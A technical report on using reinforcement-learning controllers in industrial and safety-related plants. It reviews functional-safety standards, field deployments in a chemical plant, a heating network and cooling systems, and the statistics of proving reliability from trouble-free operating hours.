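Testing every branch of the code is a weak check on a neural network. A hand-written trip might have two branches, one for pressure above 12 bar and one for pressure below it, and two tests would run both. A network computes the same weighted sums for every input, so one test runs all the code but reveals almost nothing about how the network responds to other inputs.

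The lack of a full specification is a deeper problem. An engineer can check a hand-written trip against a requirement such as "close the valve above 12 bar". Developers often use training because no one can write such a requirement for the whole task, and TR 5469 lists the missing specification among the obstacles to verification. The training data partly replace the specification, so if they leave out an important case, the model is wrong there even if the developers followed their procedure correctly.

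Existing standards can still cover some parts of an AI system. Engineers can review the software libraries that run a network as they would any other software. They can also read and verify some learned models after training, such as a linear function with a handful of coefficients, and the report would then let them use existing standards. A surrogate model small enough to read might qualify too, but only if it ran the plant itself rather than explaining a network that did.

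*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, similarly concludes that other safety arguments will have to fill the gap between how developers build AI and what safety standards recommend. It adds that there are not yet generally agreed norms for good practice, and it recommends precaution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is real.

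### What IEC 61508 and its successors say about AI

The current edition of IEC 61508's software part, from 2010, contains an entry on artificial intelligence. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, summarises it as advising against AI at every level above SIL 1 and taking no position at SIL 1. This summary is broader than the entry, which is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and appears in a list of techniques for making software tolerate faults. The entry was written for that particular use, not as a ruling on neural-network controllers. A developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" by justifying the choice to the assessor, so the entry is not a ban. TR 5469 says that the entry is under review for future editions and that some other safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

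TR 5469 offers a classification in place of a single verdict. It first considers what the AI does:

- At level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system while the plant runs.
- At level B, developers use it only as a tool for building such a system.
- At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- At level D, it has no effect on the safety function, because designers have separated the two well enough.

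The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system. A learned pressure controller does this, so most learned controllers on hazardous processes would be at level C. One that adjusts only the product blend and cannot affect anything hazardous might be at level D.

The classification then sorts the technology by how well engineers can check it. Class I covers AI they can develop and review under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing or a monitor. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Deep networks usually fall into class II or III. Existing safety concepts are enough for any class at level D, but a class III component has no accepted route to approval at levels A to C.

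Levels A to C also require training to finish before use. A policy that keeps learning on the running plant would have to be at level D, where it can't affect safety. This is a strong argument for freezing a policy that controls a hazardous process.

TR 5469 is informative, so no one can certify a product against it. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to turn its ideas into firmer provisions. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, that part contains requirements for using AI inside safety functions, using conventional safety functions to protect against an AI system, and using AI to design safety functions. It is meant to be used alongside existing safety standards and does not replace them. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part gives guidance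 on the same topics, and the series is to cover all AI technologies, with particular detail on machine learning.

The third part, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft in spring 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Texts at that stage can still change considerably. An owner planning a learned controller now can use the drafts to see where the requirements are heading, but would be unwise to design to their exact wording.

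### A bright line drawn by suppliers

Some companies that sell control systems have proposed a simpler rule. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing from a working group hosted by the International Society of Automation's cybersecurity alliance, and it supports research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. Participants came from ABB, Honeywell, Schneider Electric and other suppliers, and from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. The briefing is not an official position of the society.

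The group sorts control systems into three levels of criticality. The highest includes both safety-related systems in nuclear plants and grid systems whose failure could cause cascading blackouts. At this level, generative AI may advise but not act, and a human "command broker" makes every decision. CISA also warns against using language models in safety decisions. Classical machine learning, by contrast, may act autonomously at every level, and the group's table lists "advanced safety instrumented systems" among its permitted uses.

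The argument for the distinction is that a frozen machine-learning model, unlike most language models, is deterministic, so engineers can repeat a test and get the same result. This is a real advantage, but a deterministic program can still be wrong, as the one with 21 bar in place of 12 is. The briefing also describes machine learning as adjusting itself with use, which would remove that advantage. It claims that semi-formal methods can mostly verify the algorithms, but TR 5469 describes the parameters of neural networks as often too complex to understand, analyse and verify.

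One of the briefing's own fictional cases illustrates the weakness. A machine-learning forecast overestimates how much power a vehicle-charging station can safely draw. The operator accepts the recommendation, the line overloads, and part of the network loses power, even though the model is the permitted kind of AI and a human made the decision. The incident team recommends connecting the two control systems and checking the advice against live measurements. These measures would help with any kind of model.

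The briefing is inconsistent about nuclear plants. Its text recommends that the regulator restrict any AI that supports or controls safety-related functions, meaning those the plant relies on during and after the accidents it was designed to withstand. For the next category down, "important to safety", it recommends case-by-case assessment. Its table, however, shows autonomous machine learning as acceptable in safety-related systems. The text's more cautious position seems the better guide, because the case for the table's position depends on determinism. Both positions are suppliers' proposals, not the regulator's rules.

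The briefing is more useful on an earlier change, the replacement of circuit boards with software in American nuclear plants. Until about 2010, circuit boards performed certain safety-related tasks, including shutting down the reactor, and engineers could test their logic fully. The software that replaced them often ran to well over 20,000 lines, which some engineers regard as the limit for formal methods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still approved these upgrades, after many applications had discussed using performance tests in place of full proof. For some extremely high-impact systems, engineers also put a simple logic device, which they could test completely, around the complex one to keep it within bounds.

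### Keep learned components out, or build around them?

The case for keeping learned components out of safety functions is strongest where the function is simple. "Close the feed above 12 bar" needs a sensor, a comparison and a valve. A network could at best match the comparison, and engineers would lose logic they can read and test in full. HSE advises favouring simple technical solutions over complex ones. Keeping learning out of the trip also protects against shared mistakes, because a learned controller and a learned trip trained on the same plant data could both miss the same upset.

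Supporters of admitting learned components can point out that engineers once raised much the same objections to computers. Lundteigen recounts that before the 1980s safety logic ran on electrical relays, and many specialists doubted whether programmable controllers could replace them. Relays were easier to understand and verify. Software faults could stay hidden for years until particular conditions triggered them, changes could introduce new faults, and the methods for developing safe software were immature. Industry developed those methods, and programmable systems brought better diagnostics and could handle plants too large for relays. Learned components might follow the same path, but the comparison is weakened by the fact that programmers write conventional code from a specification that someone else can check it against.

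Some hazards also cannot be detected with a simple measurement. For example, learned software may be the only practical way to recognise a person in a robot's path from a camera image. Process plants have fewer such hazards than one might expect. A learned monitor might have detected that the level reading at Texas City was falling while the tower filled, but subtracting the flow out from the flow in would also have revealed it. Anyone proposing a learned safety function must first show that no such calculation would suffice.

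Most who would admit learned components want to surround them with conventional ones. TR 5469 considers a system that tolerates failures preferable to one that relies only on improving the AI. A monitor can switch to a conventional controller when the network's inputs or outputs look wrong. Checking each measurement against a simple range is unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, though, because every reading can be normal on its own while the combination is new. Alternatively, a limiter can restrict what the network may do. If the limits are too tight, the controller ends up copying the limiter and its training is wasted. Limiting only the valve position may also not be enough, because pressure can keep rising after the feed closes. The limiter has to act early enough to allow for this, which requires a trustworthy model of the process.

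Developers can also train several networks separately and let them vote. Voting helps only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes, so the report suggests using different teams, training data and sensors. It also calls for evidence from testing and simulation that the networks do not fail together.

The two camps mostly agree that when a learned controller stays outside the safety function, the conventional safety system remains in place and the controller gets no more credit than any other. They disagree about the trip itself. As a compromise, a plant can add a learned monitor that can shut the process down early but can't block or delay the conventional trip. If the monitor misses a hazard, the plant is no worse protected than before. The owner still has to pay for the full conventional safety system, since the monitor gets no credit in the calculation, and each false alarm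 adds a shutdown and a restart.

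## How have learned controllers performed in working plants?

A learned controller has run part of a Japanese chemical plant for more than four years, and others have cut the energy used for cooling in several data centres, according to the companies involved. University researchers have published fewer and shorter trials. In one, a controller that did well in simulation did worse on the real plant than the simple rules it replaced.

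### A butadiene tower in Japan

The longest record comes from ENEOS Materials' plant at Yokkaichi, where a distillation tower separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Waste heat supplies some of the tower's energy and steam supplies more. Two valves largely determine how steady the liquid level is and how much waste heat the tower can use. Neither PID nor predictive control had worked on them, partly because rain and snow kept disturbing the process. Operators therefore adjusted both valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

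ENEOS chose this task because it did not want to replace conventional control where that already worked well, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in its production technology department. The company started the project with Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, in August 2020, while the plant still belonged to JSR. Yokogawa had developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and had tried it on a laboratory rig of three water tanks.

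The team built a simulator of the tower and trained the policy in it. Yokogawa (2022) describes the checks that followed. Engineers ran the policy on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They repeated this with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If a policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the engineers trained it further.

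The policy then ran in advisory mode for six months. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the valve settings they accepted into the plant's DCS. At one round every 15 minutes, a trial running day and night would have produced about 17,000 rounds.

The team let the policy move the valves itself only after that. Fixed rules limited its actions, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. Operators could stop it at any time and return to normal DCS operation, though for these two valves that meant adjusting them by hand.

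The policy controlled the valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product, though a run this short is weak evidence about rare failures. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run may have lasted 35 days partly because the operators had someone to call. On an ordinary night shift, they might well have switched the controller off, as operators often do with predictive controllers.

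A revised model went into service in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Over the following year, it kept working despite outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and daily changes in the feed. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. The plant's staff say it keeps the level within 5% of the target, and they would like to reach 2%. By 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of use, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model.

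The companies also report about 40% less steam use than under manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was half of the tower's steam, for example, total steam use would fall by 20%. The companies also compared the controller with the operators' earlier performance, not with another controller under the same conditions.

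Yokogawa's accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the model changed after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. The customer story says a new version started after the shutdown. If engineers revised the model to suit the modified plant, its continued use is much weaker evidence that a frozen policy can tolerate such changes.

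All of this comes from the two companies or from an article that Yokogawa sponsored, based on a talk at Yokogawa's conference. The claim that the 35-day test was a world first is based on Yokogawa's own survey. The strongest evidence is probably that ENEOS still uses the controller, since a plant has little reason to keep one that spoils its product. But "model-related problems" would not include a failed sensor, a network fault or an operator switching the policy off. The accounts show four years of use but don't give a service factor, the fraction of that time the policy was in control.

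### A heating network in Darmstadt

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt compared a learned controller with an automatic one, which is a harder test than a comparison with manual control. The heating network at their ETA Research Factory has a gas boiler, a heat store, and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to produce both heat and electricity. The controller has to keep the water hot enough (70°C during production) at low cost. It can save money by running the power units when electricity is expensive and storing the heat for later.

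Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a trial in which a policy decided every three minutes which equipment to switch on or off and which preset temperatures to use. Lademann also led the trial, so this is not an outside review, but it is independent of any supplier. Existing local controls ran the pumps and valves. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range, the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that range.

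| | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Real plant, 3 days: rules | Real plant, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time of power units, a measure of wear (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
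| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18% and did better on every other measure except wear. On the real plant, it cost about 4% more than the rule-based controller, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. The plant ran stably throughout. The real-plant results include any time the fallback controller was in charge, so they describe the learned controller and its fallback together.

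The test lasted only three days, and the heat stores started in different states for the two controllers. A cost difference of 0.3 cents could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the temperature shortfall.

The policy behaved much the same in simulation and on the plant. It used the heat store constantly, switching often between charging and discharging, and never ran the second power unit. This steadied the temperature but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest three causes. The policy had no forecasts, so it could not anticipate good times to generate. The reward may not have encouraged delayed savings enough. The discount factor γ also gave too little weight to the future. For example, with a γ of 0.99 per three-minute step, a saving 12 hours (240 steps) away counts for only 0.99²⁴⁰, or 9%, of its value.

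These causes explain why the policy missed potential savings, but they were present in simulation too, so they don't explain why it did worse on the plant. The researchers point to the simulator as the reason. They had calibrated it against real data, and over a two-day check its totals were within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. But a total can look accurate when errors in different hours cancel out. Several calibrated values had also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests a fault in the model or the measurements.

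If the simulator overstates how much heat is left in the store, a policy trained on it will learn to turn the boiler off a little too early, and the real water will fall below its target temperature. Training tends to make such errors worse, because the algorithm reinforces whatever earns a high reward in the simulator, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. The heat in the real store was also hard to measure, because hot water sits in layers above cold and each tank had only three temperature sensors.

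Lademann and colleagues add that unfamiliar behaviour may reduce operator acceptance even when a controller performs well, though they did not measure acceptance in the trial. An operator who saw one of the two power units idle for three days would reasonably suspect a mistake, and would have been partly right.

The factory was a favourable site for the trial because it has more sensors than most industrial systems and the weather hardly affects this network. The team has published its data in Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026), *Supplementary Material*, which includes trials of a predictive controller and a market-based one on the same network. Other researchers can therefore check the results, unlike the steam savings at Yokkaichi.

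The six months in advisory mode may well have contributed to the better result at Yokkaichi, because the team could compare the policy with the real tower and correct it. But the ENEOS policy also had only two valves to move, and it was compared with an operator who had to adjust them by hand among other duties.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

Cooling has attracted more trials than any other task covered here. Google began in 2016 with a controller that only advised operators, and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. By August 2018, Google had given the controller direct control at several data centres, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Operators had asked about automating the process because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort.

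*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's closed-loop system. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked them again. If the software broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rules at any time. Google restricted the system to a narrower range of conditions, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

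At launch, efficiency was 12% better than the historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% better. Google attributes the increase to more training data, but because the baseline was the sites' own past performance, changes in weather, server load or equipment could account for some of it.

This system may not count as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out for lack of a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control. Google and DeepMind researchers later described its algorithm as similar to their own reinforcement learning method for buildings. In either case, trained networks chose the actions, so the practical questions about availability and operator understanding are the same.

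The later work gives better evidence. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report trials with Trane, a maker of building controls, at a university and at a complex containing shops, flats and a clinic. The learned controller adjusted 12 setpoints and switched equipment on and off. It alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. Energy use under the learned controller was 9% lower at one site and 13% lower at the other.

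These savings are much smaller than the earlier 30% and 40%, and probably more trustworthy. Trane had tuned its own controller before the trials, which may explain part of the difference. Commercial buildings are also harder to cool than data centres because demand changes with the number of people inside. The savings shrank on hot days with heavy demand, when the equipment was running near full capacity and the controller had few options.

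Luo and colleagues had no simulator, so they trained on data from the buildings, where the old rules had kept many settings the same. A network could therefore predict energy use quite accurately from the weather and the load without using the settings, which made it useless for choosing them. The team detected this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. They then favoured data from the learned controller's own operation, which covered a wider range of settings.

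Writing down the limits was also difficult, because building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list every rule in advance. The controller had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, and some combinations left it with no permitted action. It broke the limits on conditions about as often as Trane's controller did. Sensors also drifted, and readings jumped when staff recalibrated them.

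The team retrained the network every day, so no version was in control for more than a day. The trials are therefore better evidence for the training procedure than for any particular network. An owner who wanted to run one of these networks for years without retraining it would need to test that separately.

Meta has used a simulator for a simpler task, choosing how much air the fans supply. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a policy has set the airflow at one pilot region since 2021. It has cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average while keeping temperatures within specification. Meta was extending the method to other existing data centres in 2024. Meta is the only source for these results.

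Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that accurate simulators of a server room are very hard to build. They therefore trained a policy only on records from a commercial data centre in China. The policy directly controlled the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units every few minutes. It ran for more than 2,000 hours over 2024, including one stretch of 14 days, and the researchers observed no breach of the temperature limits.

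The researchers report savings of 14% to 21% compared with PID control. These savings are in the energy used by the room's cooling units relative to the servers' energy, and exclude the chillers that supply the cold water. The policy tended to run the fans slower and open the water valves slightly wider, which could shift some of the work to the chillers. The researchers expect the chillers' extra energy use to be marginal, but the saving for the whole cooling system remains somewhat uncertain. The paper's authors include staff from the company that supported the trials.

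Strong conventional controllers can reduce or remove the advantage of learning. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, tested home energy systems and found equal costs for simple rules, machine learning and optimisation. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports savings of about 21% for a learned controller in a house, comparable to those from model predictive control. These results show that the size of a saving depends heavily on what the learned controller replaces. Houses are much simpler than critical plants, however, so the results do not establish how learned controllers compare with conventional ones in industry.

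### Giving the policy control in stages

Most of these projects gave the policy more control gradually. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulated test environment for liquid cooling in supercomputers, proposes a similar path but does not report a completed deployment. Developers would first train the policy in simulation and build limits around it, then test it with real control hardware. They would next run it in shadow mode, where it reads live data and computes actions that the software only logs. Only then would the policy control the plant, in phases.

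Shadow mode is safe, but it cannot show what the policy's own actions would lead to, because the existing controller is still running the plant. A policy might make sensible suggestions under the conditions the old controller maintains, yet slowly push the plant into unfamiliar conditions once it has control. Advisory mode can reveal this problem because operators carry out the policy's recommendations. But they also reject the bad ones, so a good record in advisory mode is partly due to the operators.

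Controlling only some of the equipment also limits the risk. At the Chinese data centre, the operator at first allowed Zhan and colleagues to control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room. The team moved on to 6 units, and later to all 11. Units still under PID control could make up for the policy's mistakes, so good results with 4 units did not guarantee good results with 11, and the team had to test each step.

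Staged deployment also gives operators time to get used to the controller, which may matter most where a shutdown would be expensive. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) predicts that operators of the largest supercomputers will be reluctant to trust an optimiser whose workings they can't see. At Yokkaichi, though, operators were still nervous after six months of advice from the controller.

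### Forecasts and advice on the power grid

The Texas grid operator ERCOT manages 90% of the state's electricity load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning, neither of which controls the grid. One tool forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand from large flexible customers, and the other detects unusual prices in the electricity market.

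ERCOT sees further uses in decision support, where software would give operators recommendations during critical moments. It also says reinforcement learning could balance supply and demand, but presents this as a possibility for the industry, not something it does itself. It notes that experts may hesitate to trust recommendations they can't understand, especially where reliability is crucial. Other operators may have gone further, but ERCOT's position suits a power grid, because people and conventional controls have time to correct a wrong forecast, while the effects of a wrong control action can spread quickly.

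### What the cases share and what would go unpublished

| Plant | What the controller sets | Time in closed loop | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene tower, Yokkaichi | Two valves | 35 days, then over four years of routine use | About 40% less steam than manual control | Yokogawa, Control Global |
| Heating network, Darmstadt | On/off switches, preset temperatures | 3 days | Larger temperature shortfall, slightly higher cost | Lademann and colleagues |
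| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | Nine months by mid-2018 | About 30% better efficiency than in the past | Gamble and Gao |
| Two building complexes | 12 setpoints, on/off switches | Alternate days for 3 months each | 9% and 13% less energy | Luo and colleagues |
| Meta data centres, one region | Airflow setpoint | Since 2021 | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water | Meta |
| Data centre in China | Fan speeds, water valves | Over 2,000 hours in total | 14–21% less energy for cooling units, relative to servers | Zhan and colleagues |

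The processes in the table are mostly slow. The reported control intervals range from two to 15 minutes, so a person or a fallback controller usually has time to step in. Each controller also has a narrow task with an easily measured benefit, usually energy savings. None of the cases comes from a refinery, a gas plant, a water works or a nuclear reactor. The cases show that learned controllers can do useful work on processes that tolerate errors, but they are weak evidence about processes where a bad action causes harm within seconds.

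The table also probably makes learned controllers look more successful than they are. Suppliers have a commercial reason to announce successes, but not to announce that a plant switched its controller off after six months. Judging by the refining industry's own figures, predictive controllers often fall out of use in this way. The one clearly disappointing result in the table comes from a university, where researchers can publish such a result as a useful finding.

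Some failures happen before a controller reaches the plant. ENEOS and Yokogawa sent unsatisfactory policies back for more training but did not report how many. Zhan and colleagues give a rare account of such failures because they also built a small test room with 22 servers, where exceeding the limits would do little harm. Two other learned methods used less energy there but let the air get too warm. A commercial data centre is unlikely to allow such a trial and even less likely to publish the result.

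Other failures can go unnoticed in a successful deployment. A limit may block a dangerous action, or an operator may take over for an hour, without changing the yearly energy saving. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but do not say how often any of them was triggered. A buyer could learn more from a deployment's logs than from its savings, especially from the hours when the policy was off, the number of handovers and the reason for each.

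## How much trouble-free running would show that a learned controller is reliable enough?

If a buyer finds no failures in a deployment's logs, the strength of that evidence depends mainly on how long the controller ran. Under simple assumptions, T hours without a failure support a mean time between failures of about T/3, so a year without a failure supports a mean of only four months.

### Where the factor of three comes from

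With a constant failure rate λ, the probability of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A clean record is unlikely if the rate is high, so engineers rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that such a limit describes how severe the test was. A controller with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The limit does not mean there is a 95% probability that the controller is good enough.

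The policy at Yokkaichi ran for 840 hours in its first closed-loop test. A trouble-free run supports a mean time between failures of about a third of its length, so this test supports 280 hours, or less than 12 days. Four full years would support about 11,700 hours. The lowest dangerous failure rate that a plant may claim for an ordinary control system is one in 100,000 hours, and demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 trouble-free hours, or 34 years.

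A single failure makes a large difference. The borderline rate is then the one that gives no failures or one failure 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05, so λ = 4.74/T

| Running time | Mean time between failures supported, no failures | Supported, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours (35 days) | 280 hours | 177 hours |
| 8,760 hours (1 year) | 2,920 hours | 1,850 hours |
| 35,040 hours (4 years) | 11,700 hours | 7,390 hours |
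| 300,000 hours (34 years) | 100,000 hours | 63,200 hours |

After one failure, the 34-year test becomes a 54-year test.

Controllers that are reliable enough often fail such tests too. To support a claim that it averages 5,000 hours between failures, a controller must run for 15,000 hours without failing. A controller whose true mean is exactly 5,000 hours has only a 5% chance of lasting that long. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true mean of about 142,000 hours.

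A failure-free record can also be used to estimate how long it will last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show that after T hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another t hours without failure at T/(T + t). After 840 hours without failure, the chance of another 840 is 50%, and the chance of another full year is 9%. After four years without failure, the chance of a fifth is 80%.

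### Which hours count

These figures are valid only if the same controller ran throughout, under the conditions in which it will be used, and someone would have noticed any failure.

Retraining can change every weight in the network, so it produces a new controller that may mishandle a situation the old one handled well. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair to ordinary software can likewise reduce reliability by any amount. The only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The count of trouble-free hours therefore restarts at zero after retraining, unless there is good evidence that the old and new versions are alike. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, for example, daily retraining meant that no version could support a mean time between failures of more than 8 hours.

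The operating conditions matter as much as the length of the run. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for learned vehicle components in each kind of situation. In a process plant, startups are an obvious case to separate. Suppose a policy has run for four years and handled two startups without trouble. Nearly all of those 35,040 hours are steady running. For startups alone, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability p comes from (1 − p)² = 0.05, which gives 78%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one startup in ten goes wrong would take 29 successful startups, or 116 years for a unit that restarts every four years.

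A long run may also test the same conditions repeatedly. If the feed and the weather barely change for a month, the later hours test almost nothing new. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a nuclear protection system as their example and find that assuming independent tests can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long test. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) also find cases where a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is probably because a perfect record may mean that the tests were all alike.

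The last assumption is that failures show up in the record. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2016) lists detailed logs of all relevant parameters and the absence of masked failures among the requirements. In a plant, limiters and brief operator takeovers routinely mask failures. Only hours with the policy switched on count as evidence, so at a service factor of 80%, four years provide 28,000 hours rather than 35,000. Those hours are probably also the easier ones, because operators tend to take over when conditions get difficult.

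### Pooling hours from several plants

Pooling operating hours across plants shortens the test. Ten plants running the same controller collect 300,000 hours in about three and a half years. Pooling is valid when all the plants run the same frozen policy on similar equipment, under similar conditions, and record failures in the same way. A failure at one plant then counts against all of them. The total also has to include plants that abandoned the controller, since leaving them out removes the worst records.

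Suppose the ten plants each run for 30,000 hours without a failure. Their combined record supports a mean of 100,000 hours between failures for the group, but each plant's record alone supports only 10,000. If one plant had unusual feed and a true mean of 15,000 hours, it would have a 14% chance of running for 30,000 hours without a failure. An owner who expects their plant to be unusual should give the pooled figure less weight.

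Operating records from different plants are hard to pool for learned controllers, because developers often train a separate controller for each plant. The controllers then share a training method but not weights. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a method by its past successes. If the method has worked n times out of n and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a training method has produced good controllers at five out of five plants, the chance that it produces a good one at a sixth is 6/7, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new case may differ from the old ones in some way no one has noticed.

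### Why testing runs out

Butler and Finelli of NASA set out the classic argument about the limits of testing in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight computer can have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 running at once.

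They also considered two shortcuts. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one program in their data, however, the last fault that had to be fixed for the extrapolation to reach the target would take 340,000 years to find. The second is to use voting among versions written by separate teams, which gives a very high calculated reliability only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, coincident failures were much more common than independence would predict. Engineers can't rule out rarer coincident failures by testing, since versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably run for a century without doing so.

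Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different method. They followed a military-style command and control system through 130 failures and repairs. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less.

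This argument is strongest for failure rates below one in 10 million hours, which Butler and Finelli call the ultrareliable region. Ordinary process control, at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, is in their "moderate" range. They also make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. Many learned controllers are slow. For example, a policy that acts every 15 minutes makes 1.2 million decisions in 300,000 hours, or 34 years. If a simulator needs a tenth of a second for each decision, the test takes 33 hours.

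A long simulated test is only as good as its simulator. In their own review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt now is whether the test set-up can be trusted, including the method for deciding whether a run has passed. At Darmstadt, a million simulated hours would only have repeated the heating simulator's errors.

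Littlewood and Strigini argue that the lowest failure probability anyone can justify claiming depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. They never proposed a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, although other writers often credit their 1993 paper with one. The 2011 review corrects this misreading.

### Starting with some confidence

The strongest reply to the limits argument is that engineers usually also have design reviews, simulation results and experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the running hours, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which no one can justify. When the record contains few or no failures, the details of that distribution can decide the result.

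Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for self-driving cars, the assessor states one belief: with probability θ, the system meets a strict engineering goal ε. The mathematics then finds the least favourable distribution that is consistent with this belief. For a failure-free record, it has two points. The system either just meets the goal, or is just worse than the rate p that the assessor wants to claim. In terms of running hours, the confidence in the claim is approximately

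θ·e^(−εT) / (θ·e^(−εT) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pT))

As T grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks faster than the first, and confidence rises.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles without a fatality would support a claim that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. The classical 3/T rule requires 275 million. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

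The same formula can be applied to a plant where the claim is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and the goal is a hundred times stricter. With 90% prior confidence that the controller meets the goal, the required test falls from the classical 300,000 hours to about 75,000, or less than nine years at one site. With 50% confidence, it is almost exactly the classical figure, and with 10% it rises to about 520,000 hours.

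The case therefore depends on where the 90% prior confidence comes from. In the car example, it could come from simple safety channels that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. A plant could similarly put a conventional limiter around its policy, and the prior confidence would then be mostly confidence in the limiter. Success in simulation is weaker support, because the training exploited the same simulator. The method also penalizes failures heavily. In one of the car calculations, a single fatality raised the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with about 1 billion under standard Bayesian assumptions. Trouble-free running, however long, cannot support a claim stricter than the goal itself.

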